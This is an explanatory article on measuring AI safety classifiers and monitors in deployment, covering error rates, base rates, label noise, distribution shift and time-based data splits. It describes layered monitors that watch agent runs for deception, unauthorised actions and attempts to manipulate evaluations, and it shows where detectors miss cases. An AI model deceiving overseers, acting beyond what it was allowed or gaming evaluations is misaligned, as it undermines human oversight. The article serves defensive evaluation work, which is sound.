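# Testing AI safety classifiers and monitors under deployment conditions: data splits, base rates and measured performance

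## Safety classifiers, monitors and how their accuracy is measured

AI developers use safety classifiers and monitors to catch harmful requests, attacks and unsafe behaviour. A safety classifier is a model that scores an input or output for harm or attack, often so that the developer can block it. A monitor scores an AI system's conversations, written reasoning or actions so that people or other programs can review or stop the suspicious ones. One model can do both jobs. Developers test both on examples already labelled harmful or harmless but then rely on them for unlabelled traffic, which makes their accuracy in deployment hard to measure.

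The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI, describes monitoring in its *Technical primer* (2026) as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies so that automated safeguards or human reviewers can intervene. It adds that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are not yet well understood.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists monitoring among the company's main protections. The company now monitors most internal and external use of its frontier models, and all internal use that involves tools, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a monitor detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job. According to Raj's *Stopped in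 35 secs* (2026), the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a stop request.

### An input filter, a probe and a reviewer of agent runs

An input filter scores a user's prompt. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built several at the AI company Anthropic to detect attempts to get bioweapons instructions from its Claude models. Some of these filters were small language models from the same family as the model they protected. The team appended a fixed question about biological harm to each prompt and trained the small model to answer "harmful" or "not". The probability of "harmful" can serve as the filter's score. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises computing costs at the time of use by about 25%, because the second model has to run on every prompt.

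A probe avoids most of that extra computation because it reuses work the guarded model already does. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. One of the probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested computes a score at every token. It keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half and all earlier scores together count for the other half, then reports the highest average.

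That last step matters for long prompts. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the running average climbs above 0.99, while a plain average would be 0.01. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. The team estimated that the probe adds roughly 0.1% to the guarded model's computation, but this figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real architecture confidential.

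An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Reviewers of agent runs have to look at more than individual messages, because a harmful run may contain no single alarming message. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer is an AI model that examines an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. On OpenAI's internal coding traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. If it flags something,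 the investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can write and run code to examine the evidence.

### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

The developer chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on what happens after a case is flagged. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI aims to catch as many risks as possible with its first-layer probes and accepts some false alarms because the next layer checks more closely. A filter that refuses a user's request outright has no later check to correct its false alarms.

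Suppose a developer has built a misuse monitor that scores whole conversations with a chatbot. The developer tests it on 1,000 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, and at the chosen threshold the monitor flags 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. A table of this kind, with the truth in the rows and the detector's verdict in the columns, is a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
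|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 910 | 1,090 | 2,000 |

"Positive" here means harmful, in the way that a positive medical test means disease. All the usual figures come from these four counts.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags (900 out of 1,000, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags (10 out of 1,000, or 1%). Each of these rates is calculated from a single row of the table. Precision, which is calculated from a column, is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful (900 out of 910, or 98.9%). It determines how much of a human reviewer's day goes on false alarms.

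Precision is calculated from both rows, so it depends on how many conversations of each kind the tester included. The share of positives in a population is its base rate, or prevalence. In this test the base rate is 50% by design, and precision drops when harmful conversations are rarer than that. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also combines both rows, and here it is 1,890 out of 2,000, or 94.5%.

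F1 folds precision and recall into one number. It is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to the same thing as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

For the monitor, F1 is 1,800 / 1,910, or 0.942. The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to get a good F1. With precision of 100% and recall of 10%, F1 is only 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. The formula doesn't use the 990 true negatives. F1 also changes with the base rate, because precision does.

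All the figures so far are for one threshold. To see how the monitor performs at other thresholds, the developer can lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the opposite corner, where it flags everything. The operating point is the point on the curve for the threshold in use. For the example monitor, this is a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 90%.

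The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every harmful conversation above every harmless one gets 1.

The test set contains a million such pairs (1,000 times 1,000), and the confusion matrix shows the order of most of them. Each of the 900 flagged harmful conversations scores higher than each of the 990 unflagged harmless ones, so 891,000 pairs are in the right order. The 100 missed harmful conversations all score below the 10 false alarms, so 1,000 pairs are in the wrong order. The matrix doesn't show the order of the other 108,000. The monitor's AUROC is therefore between 0.891 and 0.999, and narrowing that range requires the full list of scores.

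The AUROC also does not specify an operating point, and it averages over many thresholds that no developer would use. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured the area under the curve only for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because performance at low false positive rates determines whether a classifier is fit for production.

### Random splits and cross-validation

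The 2,000 test conversations usually come from the same pool as the training data. Suppose the developer has 10,000 labelled conversations, half of them harmful. A random split assigns 8,000 to training and 2,000 to testing, drawing separately from the harmful and harmless conversations so that both sets stay half harmful. The developer trains the monitor on the first set and computes the confusion matrix on the second. The sets must be separate because a model can memorise its training examples and do very well on them while learning little that applies to other conversations. Careful developers also set aside a third part, the validation set, to choose the threshold and other settings, so that the test set doesn't influence any choice.

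Cross-validation uses the same pool more thoroughly. The developer randomly divides the 10,000 conversations into five parts, or folds, of 2,000 each, trains the monitor on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The developer then repeats this four times, holding out a different fold each time, so that every conversation is used for testing exactly once, and averages the five results. The spread between the results gives a rough idea of how much they depend on the way the conversations happened to be divided.

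Both methods assume that future conversations will come from the same distribution as the 10,000 in the pool. If they do, the test conversations represent future ones, and 90% and 1% are fair estimates of the monitor's rates in use, subject to sampling error.

A random split makes the training and test sets alike. Both contain the same months, sources, attack templates, annotators' habits and share of harmful cases. This helps when measuring how well the monitor has learned the pool, but it doesn't show the developer how the pool compares with deployment traffic. Five-fold cross-validation doesn't show this either, because all five folds come from the same pool. Close agreement among the five results shows that the estimate is stable, but it may still differ from the monitor's performance in deployment.

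The assumption is hard to meet with safety data because the pool is seldom a sample of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, split evenly between harmful and harmless. But when they estimated running costs, they assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic.

The team also went beyond a random split for testing. Its harmful test cases included around 4,000 that Anthropic's researchers had made from a fixed set of dangerous questions, some disguised in ways used in training and others in new ways. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to attack its system. Classifiers with only their last layers retrained did as well on this test set as some fully retrained ones, but had much higher loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) on data like the training data. Comparing the two designs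 by loss on a random split would therefore have made the partly retrained design, which needs less compute, look worse than it was.

### How the pool and the traffic can differ

To separate the ways the pool and the traffic can differ, let *x* be a conversation and *y* its label, harmful or harmless. The pool and the traffic each have a joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which gives the frequency of every combination of conversation and label. The assumption behind the random split is that these two distributions are equal.

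The base rate can change between testing and deployment. In the example, half of the test conversations are harmful, but the share in the live service may be tiny. Statisticians call this label shift when *P*(*y*) changes but *P*(*x* | *y*) does not, meaning that harmful and harmless conversations each still look like those of the same kind in the pool. The traffic as a whole will still look different, because the proportions of the two kinds have changed.

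Inputs can change between testing and deployment as users bring other languages and tasks and attackers find new ways to disguise requests. This is called covariate shift when the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes but *P*(*y* | *x*) stays fixed, so the same conversation would get the same label in both settings. Harmless inputs can differ as much as harmful ones. Part of the harmless test data in the Anthropic study came from OR-Bench, which contains many innocent prompts that sound dangerous, and Cunningham and colleagues expected far more false positives on it than on typical user interactions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly notes that the company's internal usage reflects its own researchers' workflows, so its monitoring findings may not carry over to other deployments.

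Finally, the meaning of the label can change, so that the same conversation counts as harmless under one policy and harmful under the next. Anthropic generated its training examples from a constitution, a document that lists permitted and restricted content. The constitution restricted teaching the model new ciphers, so a prompt that did this was a positive. If that clause were removed, the same prompt would be a negative. Labels can also change without any change in the written policy, if a new team of annotators reads the instructions differently.

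These changes often happen together. When a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) spreads on a forum, it changes what harmful conversations look like and probably makes them more common, and the developer may rewrite the policy in response. Concept drift loosely means any such change over time, in the data or their labels, that makes a trained detector less accurate. Some writers use the term only for changes in what the label means.

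Some developers already distinguish performance on a prepared test set from performance in deployment. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published for its classifier of child sexual abuse images has separate parts on offline and online evaluation, and discusses precision in the online part. The example monitor's figures of 90%, 1% and 98.9% were measured on 2,000 conversations that a developer chose. Before relying on the monitor, the developer needs to know what those figures will be in deployment.

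## Describing the deployment: what is judged and how rare the target is

Before splitting any data, the developer has to write down how the monitor will be used. The description should cover what traffic the monitor will see, what counts as a positive, the unit each alarm applies to, what an alarm triggers, how many alarms staff can review, and how long the monitor will stay in use after its training data end. A vague answer to any of these can make the test results several times too high or too low.

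The population includes the languages people write in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two openly released input filters, gives error rates by language group. The smaller filter flags 4.3% of harmless prompts in English but 68.5% in a group of eight South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Tamil. On a service with 90% of its traffic in English and 10% in those languages, the false positive rate would be 0.9 × 4.3% + 0.1 × 68.5%, or 10.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the false alarms would come from the South Asian languages, and a test only in English would miss all of those.

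The definition of a positive has to be specific enough for two strangers to apply it the same way. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes an input filter for Taiwan and notes that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels there and in Singapore, although people in both places speak Mandarin. The annotators marked a prompt as unsafe only if a filter should block it outright. Sensitive prompts that the chatbot itself could handle counted as safe. Even with this rule, 420 of the 2,009 forum posts they labelled were excluded because the annotators were unsure or the posts didn't fit the criteria. A filter in use can't exclude such cases, so the definition should state how to count them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed written guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that serve as such definitions for conversations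 about mental health.

A post's topic is easy to confuse with its harmfulness. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, classified posts in two ways. Its broad taxonomy of safety-related content covers consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks, as well as the attacks themselves. A separate, narrower detector looks for text patterns typical of particular attacks, such as hidden instructions. A post that warns other agents about hidden instructions is safety-related, but blocking it would be a mistake.

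The number of false alarms a developer can handle depends on what happens after an alarm. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) sets out a plan for an imaginary AI company in which suspected jailbreaks go to the trust and safety team, stolen credentials to security, and attempts to copy the model's abilities to the lawyers. Each team has limited hours. At OpenAI, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a monitor of internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day. The example monitor would produce far more than that on a busy service. With a million conversations a day, almost all harmless, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. If reviewers can read 500 alarms a day, the rate has to be below 0.05%, because at 0.05% the false alarms alone would take up all their time.

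The last item is the time between the training data and the conversations the monitor judges. In Lee's plan, the company retrains its detector and adjusts its thresholds at intervals ranging from a week to a quarter. Suppose the training data end in March, labelling and training take until May, and the monitor then runs until August. It will judge conversations two to five months newer than its latest training data, and the test should reproduce that gap.

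### The unit of decision

A safety classifier can score a message, a conversation, an agent run or everything an account has ever done. Lee argues for scoring the user-session, one user's activity over a single period of use. A single prompt that triggers a filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing error or the start of an attack, and what the user does next helps distinguish these cases. Judging the whole account at once hides when an attack began. OpenAI similarly observes that signs of risk can be spread over several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

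Some abuse can't be seen even by examining a whole session. Lee cites a disclosure by Anthropic that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, many of which may have looked ordinary individually. Lee's detector scores one session at a time and excludes attacks that combine several methods across many accounts, because finding them requires comparing accounts.

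The unit also changes the error rates. Suppose a classifier scores each message separately, and the developer counts a conversation as flagged if any message in it is flagged. A harmless conversation then passes only if every message passes. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with probability *p*, independently of the rest, all *n* messages pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it flags the conversation is therefore

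1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 5% and ten messages, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. A rate that seems tolerable for a message becomes useless for a conversation:

| False positive rate per message | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

To keep the rate at 1% for conversations of 50 messages, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of messages.

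Long inputs have the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes checking a text that is too long for the filter by cutting it into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about four windows. If the filter's English false positive rate of 4.3% applied to each window, and the windows were independent, the filter would flag 16.1% of harmless texts of that length.

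Recall also rises with the number of harmful messages in a conversation. If a conversation contains three harmful messages and the classifier independently catches each with probability 60%, it catches at least one of them 93.6% of the time. A message-level test therefore understates both the recall and the false positive rate of the same classifier when it is used on whole conversations.

Messages in one conversation are rarely independent, though. A nurse who asks about overdoses will probably ask several such questions, and a classifier that misreads the first is likely to misread the others. Suppose one harmless conversation in ten is on a subject like this, and the classifier flags 32% of messages in those conversations and 2% in the rest. The average is still 5% per message. If each conversation has ten messages, and flags are independent within each group, the classifier flags 26.3%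 of harmless conversations, instead of the 40.1% it would flag if every message had an independent 5% chance.

That is better overall, but it flags 98% of the conversations on the sensitive subject. The expected number of false alarms is still 0.5 per conversation, and more of them now fall on the same people. If each of the *n* messages in a conversation has the same false positive rate *p*, the rate for the conversation is between *p*, if the errors always occur together, and *n* × *p* (capped at 100%), if they never do. For ten messages at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. A developer can't work out the true value from the message-level rate, and has to run the classifier on whole harmless conversations and count how many it flags.

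Base rates also differ between units. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the company's safety work. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, 0.01% of messages is 0.0035 such messages per user, and dividing by 0.07% gives five for each affected user. A monitor that scores a user's whole week would therefore have, on average, five such messages to detect for each affected user.

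The unit should normally be whatever the classifier or monitor acts on. A filter that blocks single prompts should be tested on prompts, and a monitor that suspends accounts should be tested on accounts. The developer should use the same unit for the labels, error rates, base rate and review budget.

### Estimating the base rate

The most direct way to find the base rate is to draw a random sample from the deployment traffic, in the chosen unit, and label all of it. Using only conversations that users reported or an older filter flagged would overstate the base rate, because they contain far more harmful cases than the rest. If the monitor judges conversations, the sample should also be of conversations, because a random sample of messages would over-represent long conversations.

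Estimates of the base rate are imprecise when positives are rare. If a developer labels 10,000 conversations and finds ten harmful ones, the estimated base rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. That interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes perfect labels.

Labels are never perfect, especially when a language model does the labelling to save money. The labeller has its own recall, *r*, and its own false positive rate, *f*. If the true base rate is *b*, the share of cases that the labeller marks as positive is

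*q* = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

The first term is the harmful cases it finds and the second is the harmless cases it marks by mistake. Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of screening tests:

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the labeller marks 2% of a sample as harmful, and earlier checks put its recall at 90% and its false positive rate at 1.5%. The corrected base rate is (0.02 − 0.015) / (0.90 − 0.015), or 0.56%, and about three-quarters of the marked cases are false positives. If the false positive rate is really 1.9%, the corrected base rate is 0.001 / 0.881, or 0.11%. A difference of 0.4 percentage points in the false positive rate, which few developers could measure with confidence, changes the estimate by a factor of five.

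Errors in the recall figure change the result much less. With a recall of 80% instead of 90%, the first answer rises only from 0.56% to 0.64%. When nearly all traffic is harmless, *q* and *f* are almost equal, and the formula calculates the base rate from the small difference between them. If *f* is larger than *q*, the formula gives a negative base rate. In that case, either the labeller makes too many mistakes to measure something so rare, or the estimate of *f* is wrong.

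The 1.5% estimate of *f* can easily be wrong. Suppose it came from a check on 1,000 harmless conversations, 15 of which the labeller marked as harmful. The 95% interval for *f* is then roughly 0.9% to 2.5%, and the corrected base rate could be anything from zero to 1.2%. The 1,000 conversations must also resemble ordinary traffic. If the developer picked them because they sound dangerous, the labeller will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic, and the correction will subtract too much.

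### When most of the positives are mistakes

Careful human labellers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the true base rate is 0.1%, a set of 100,000 conversations contains 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A labeller who finds all 100 harmful conversations and is right about 99.5% of the harmless ones, which most people would call good, will mark about 600 conversations as harmful, and about 500 of those will be mistakes. The apparent base rate will be 0.6%, six times the true one.

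These labels would also invalidate a test of the monitor. A perfect monitor would flag only the 100 truly harmful conversations, but the developer would compare these with the 600 conversations labeled positive and record a recall of 17%.

Something similar happened in Lee's simulation, where the true answers are known because a program generated the data. Lee scored the detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every malicious session ranks above every benign one. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels and 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would have, which the program had made late and partly wrong. The detector and the sessions were the same both times, so the drop came from the labels, but its size is weak evidence about any real company because the data are simulated.

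One remedy that takes little work is to have someone else review everything the first labeller marked. In the example, this means rereading 600 conversations rather than 100,000. Chu and colleagues had at least two annotators label each prompt independently and settled disagreements by discussion. This takes more work but can also recover harmful cases that one annotator missed. Independent labelling doesn't remove mistakes that the annotators share, such as misreading the policy in the same way.

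An audit in *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that benchmark labels err mostly by marking harmless prompts as harmful. The developers took 1,420 cases in which their filter disagreed with the labels of English-language safety benchmarks and judged each one against their own written policy. They blamed the label in 731 cases (51.5%) and the filter in 648, and left 41 undecided. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the filter's apparent misses but in only 3% of its apparent false alarms. Prompts labelled harmful included requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination. After the labels were corrected, the smaller filter's measured miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

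The developers reached this finding about their own product, and another team with a stricter policy might have sided with the benchmark more often. The audit also covered only disagreements, so it couldn't find cases where the filter agreed with a wrong label. Correcting those labels would have counted against the filter, which makes it hard to accept the report's description of its corrected figures as conservative. Still, the examples are convincing, and the direction of the errors matters for estimating base rates. Annotators who mark borderline prompts as harmful "to be safe" will find far too many positives in a random sample of traffic, where borderline harmless prompts may greatly outnumber harmful ones.

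### Rates that developers and researchers have reported

Published rates vary by a factor of almost 3,000, mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | Population and unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Agents in the Wild* | Moltbook posts, late January to early February 2026 | Any safety-related topic | 28.7% |
| Chu and colleagues | Assembled data: assistant prompts, forum post titles and generated prompts | Prompts a filter should block | 7.18% |
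| Chu and colleagues | Unique prompts to a Taiwanese assistant | The same | at least 0.23% |
| Lee | Simulated user-sessions | Eight kinds of abuse | about 2% |
| EMARKETER | ChatGPT users in a week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| heise online | ChatGPT users in a week | Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| heise online | ChatGPT messages | The same | 0.01% |
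| SecurityBrief New Zealand | OpenAI's internal coding-agent runs | Moderate-severity alerts | at most about 0.01% |

The two figures from Chu and colleagues show how the rate of unsafe prompts in a dataset can differ from the rate in the traffic it draws on. They describe 7.18% as the natural distribution of real conversations, citing its similarity to the rate in ToxicChat, an earlier collection of chatbot prompts. But only 48 of their 1,302 unsafe prompts came from people talking to an assistant. A language model wrote 633 by altering safe prompts to make them unsafe, and the other 621 were titles from a Taiwanese bulletin board. The team found the 48 by automatically scoring 21,012 unique prompts for toxicity and labelling the 930 that the scores picked out.

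Forty-eight out of 21,012 is 0.23%, about a thirtieth of the headline rate. This is a minimum if the 48 labels are right, because nobody labelled the other 20,082 prompts. If 0.5% of those were unsafe, they would add about 100 unsafe prompts and raise the rate to 0.7%. Labelling a random thousand of the unlabelled prompts would have narrowed the estimate considerably. The team had also removed repeated prompts, so the rate among all messages sent to the assistant may be different.

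Lee's 2% is a setting in a simulation. For real services, Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of individual transactions are malicious, reasoning that payment and identity checks keep out most of the automated abuse found on the open web. At the low end, a developer would have to search ten million transactions to find 1,000 malicious ones. Lee knows of no public dataset of real traffic labeled for abuse and thinks providers have good reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how much abuse got past them and show attackers what the detectors look for.

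The ChatGPT figures come from a large real service, but they concern users in distress, so a developer can't use them as the base rate for bioweapons requests. They are also estimates, and according to EMARKETER, OpenAI cautioned that conversations with distressed users are rare and hard to detect and measure.

The coding-agent figure counts alarms, many of which came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the monitor. To turn an alarm rate into a base rate, a developer would multiply it by the monitor's precision and divide by its recall. Recall is harder to estimate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but this comparison leaves out any interactions that employees didn't notice.

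None of these rates can replace a measurement of the developer's own traffic, and even a good measurement leaves wide uncertainty. The developer should test the monitor over a range of base rates. In the Rogan–Gladen example, that range would run from at least 0.1% to 0.6%, and would be wider with sampling error included. A developer who has labelled no traffic might start with a range as broad as Lee's 0.01% to 5%. The upper end should allow for temporary increases, such as after a new jailbreak spreads. The exact base rate doesn't matter much if the monitor is good enough at both ends of the range. If it is good enough only at the upper end, the developer needs to label more traffic before relying on it.

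## Splitting the data by time

In a temporal split, the developer trains the monitor on earlier data and tests it only on later data, as happens in deployment. A random split mixes earlier and later data. If a jailbreak spreads in June, some copies of it land in the training set and others in the test set, so the monitor's test score is raised by detections of an attack that a monitor trained in March could not have seen.

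To split the data by time, the developer dates every case, chooses a cut-off date, and leaves a gap for labels that arrive late. The developer then finalizes the model and threshold using only data from before the test period, and reports the results for each period separately.

### Dates and late labels

Each case should be dated by when the conversation took place, which may be long before anyone collected or labelled it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, worked out the method for detectors of malicious Android apps, using a date stored with each app. They checked this date for about 25,000 apps against the date when VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, first received the app, and the two always matched. They advise discarding impossible dates, such as those in the future.

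Synthetic prompts, like those Cunningham and colleagues used to train their filters, have no natural date. If a language model wrote them recently, it may have used attack techniques that nobody knew before the cut-off. The language model inside the monitor can also leak later knowledge if its training text runs into the test period. The cleanest solution is to start the test period after that text ends.

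Measured performance also depends on when the labels were recorded. Suppose 100 of August's conversations are harmful, and by early September reviewers have confirmed 60 of them. The other 40 are harder to recognise and are still labelled harmless. If the monitor flags 54 of the 60 and 20 of the 40, its true recall is 74%. But the developer, who knows only about the 60, records a recall of 90% and counts the 20 other correct flags as false alarms.

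The developer has to wait for labels to become stable before scoring a test period. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts become stable after about a year.

For the training set, the developer should use only the labels that existed on the training date, even if reviewers have corrected them since. Pendlebury and colleagues were less strict. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from January 2015 onwards, with no gap between the two periods, and used labels that had already had time to settle. A company training a detector in January 2015 would have had less accurate labels for the newest apps, and perhaps a worse detector as a result.

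In the earlier example, the training data end in March and the monitor starts running in May. To match that delay, the developer leaves April's conversations out of both the training and test sets and uses May to August for testing.

### Choosing the threshold before the test period

The developer should choose the threshold using validation data from the end of the period before the cut-off. When Pendlebury and colleagues tuned their detectors, they split their year of training data into eight months for training and four for validation.

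A threshold chosen on the test period makes the results look better than a deployed detector could achieve. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in systems that record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another, and search these records for attacks. They held back the last days of each dataset. They used the earlier days to choose a saved version of each model, and set the threshold at the highest score of any harmless validation case.

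Orthrus, one of the systems they tested, normally decides which scores are abnormal by clustering all the scores from the test period. They switched this step off because a deployed detector has to classify today's cases before tomorrow's scores exist, and today's cases may not include any attacks to form a cluster.

One check by Guerra and colleagues gives an idea of how much this kind of leak could inflate results, though they did not measure how much it has inflated published ones. On the Theia dataset, their model had an average F1 of 0.251 at the threshold chosen in advance. Lowering the threshold to 60% of its original value raised F1 to 0.623 and the false positive rate from about 0.01% to 0.03%. A researcher who had picked the threshold by looking at the test results could have reported the higher F1. The gain would have been much smaller on some of their other datasets.

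One study couldn't always keep its training, validation and test data in chronological order. In the usable part of the Theia data, only 10 April 2018 had an attack before the test period, so the study used that day for validation, 11 April for training, and 12 and 13 April for testing. This split keeps the test days out of every modelling choice, but validating on a day older than the training data can't show how the model's performance changes over time after training.

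They also left programs in the training data that were labeled malicious only because of a later attack. Removing them would have used knowledge from the test period and made those programs look artificially new when the test began.

### One cut-off, a rolling window or a full table

With a single cut-off, the developer trains one monitor and tracks its performance over the later months. This takes little compute and shows how long the monitor can stay in use without an update.

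Each test period has to be long enough to give stable results. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 cases per period, but their data were 10% malware. At a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 conversations would contain one harmful one on average, so a developer also has to check that each period contains enough harmful conversations. Pendlebury and colleagues also prefer a separate figure for each period to a running total, in which good early results can hide a recent drop.

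A rolling window suits a monitor that the developer retrains regularly. For example, the developer trains on data up to March and tests on May, then trains on data up to April and tests on June, and so on. Each training set can contain all the earlier data or only the most recent part, such as the latest six months. The results show how well a recently trained monitor performs, but not what happens if the developer skips an update.

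A full table of training periods against test periods covers both cases. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call it a temporal drift matrix. Here is an invented one for the example monitor, showing its recall at a fixed false positive rate, with the same delay between training data and first use as before:

| Training data up to | May | June | July | August |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
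| March | 88% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| April | | 87% | 83% | 80% |
| May | | | 86% | 84% |
| June | | | | 82% |

The top row shows the single cut-off, and the first figure in each row shows the rolling window. In the top row, recall falls by 12 points between May and August, from 88% to 76%. About half of this drop comes from August's attacks being harder, since even the monitor with the freshest data catches only 82% in August, compared with 88% in May. The developer loses the other half, from 82% to 76%, by not retraining.

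This comparison is fair only if the training sets are otherwise alike. If each one contains all the earlier data, later monitors also learn from more examples. Training every monitor on the same number of examples removes that difference.

Holzinger and Colletti also fill in the cells for periods at or before the cut-off, using the 30% of each period's data that they kept out of training. A developer can use these cells to check that a retrained monitor still catches last year's attacks. Holzinger and Colletti built such tables for school portraits, product reviews and the subjects of scientific papers. The models that did best on their own period tended to get worse fastest afterwards, so a developer who chooses a model by a random split may pick one whose performance drops quickly. None of the tasks involved an opponent trying to avoid detection.

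The main drawback of the table is that twelve monthly cut-offs require training twelve monitors, which takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a large fine-tuned model.

### TESSERACT and the malware detectors

Malware researchers had good reason to study splitting data by time before AI developers did, because published detectors of malicious Android apps had F1 scores of up to 0.99 and yet malware remained a problem. Pendlebury and colleagues rebuilt two of these detectors, used the original code for a third, and tested all three on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, which made up about 13% of the collection they drew on. Leaving those out probably made the task easier than it would be in use.

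Their method has three constraints:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app. Earlier researchers had already proposed this rule.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same window of time.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team settled on 10%.

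They trained the detectors on 2014 and tested them on 2015 and 2016. Two of the detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, also went through tests that broke the rules on time. DREBIN uses a linear model on features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses patterns in the order in which parts of an app call one another. With 10% malware in both training and test sets, the F1 scores were:

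| Test design | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Realistic time order | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation inflated the results because malware comes in families of similar programs. Random folds put at least one member of nearly every family into the training set, while in real use new families keep appearing. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and raised only 965 false alarms, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and raised 274. Both missed so many because much of the later malware looked different from the malware they were trained on.

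To compare detectors over a long test, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time, or AUT. If *f*(1), …, *f*(*N*) are the values of some metric, such as F1, in *N* successive periods, then

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

Suppose a monitor's F1 scores over five consecutive months are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50. The AUT is the mean of the averages of neighbouring months (0.85, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60), which is 0.725. The plain average of the five months is 0.72. The two differ because the AUT gives the first and last months half as much weight as the others.

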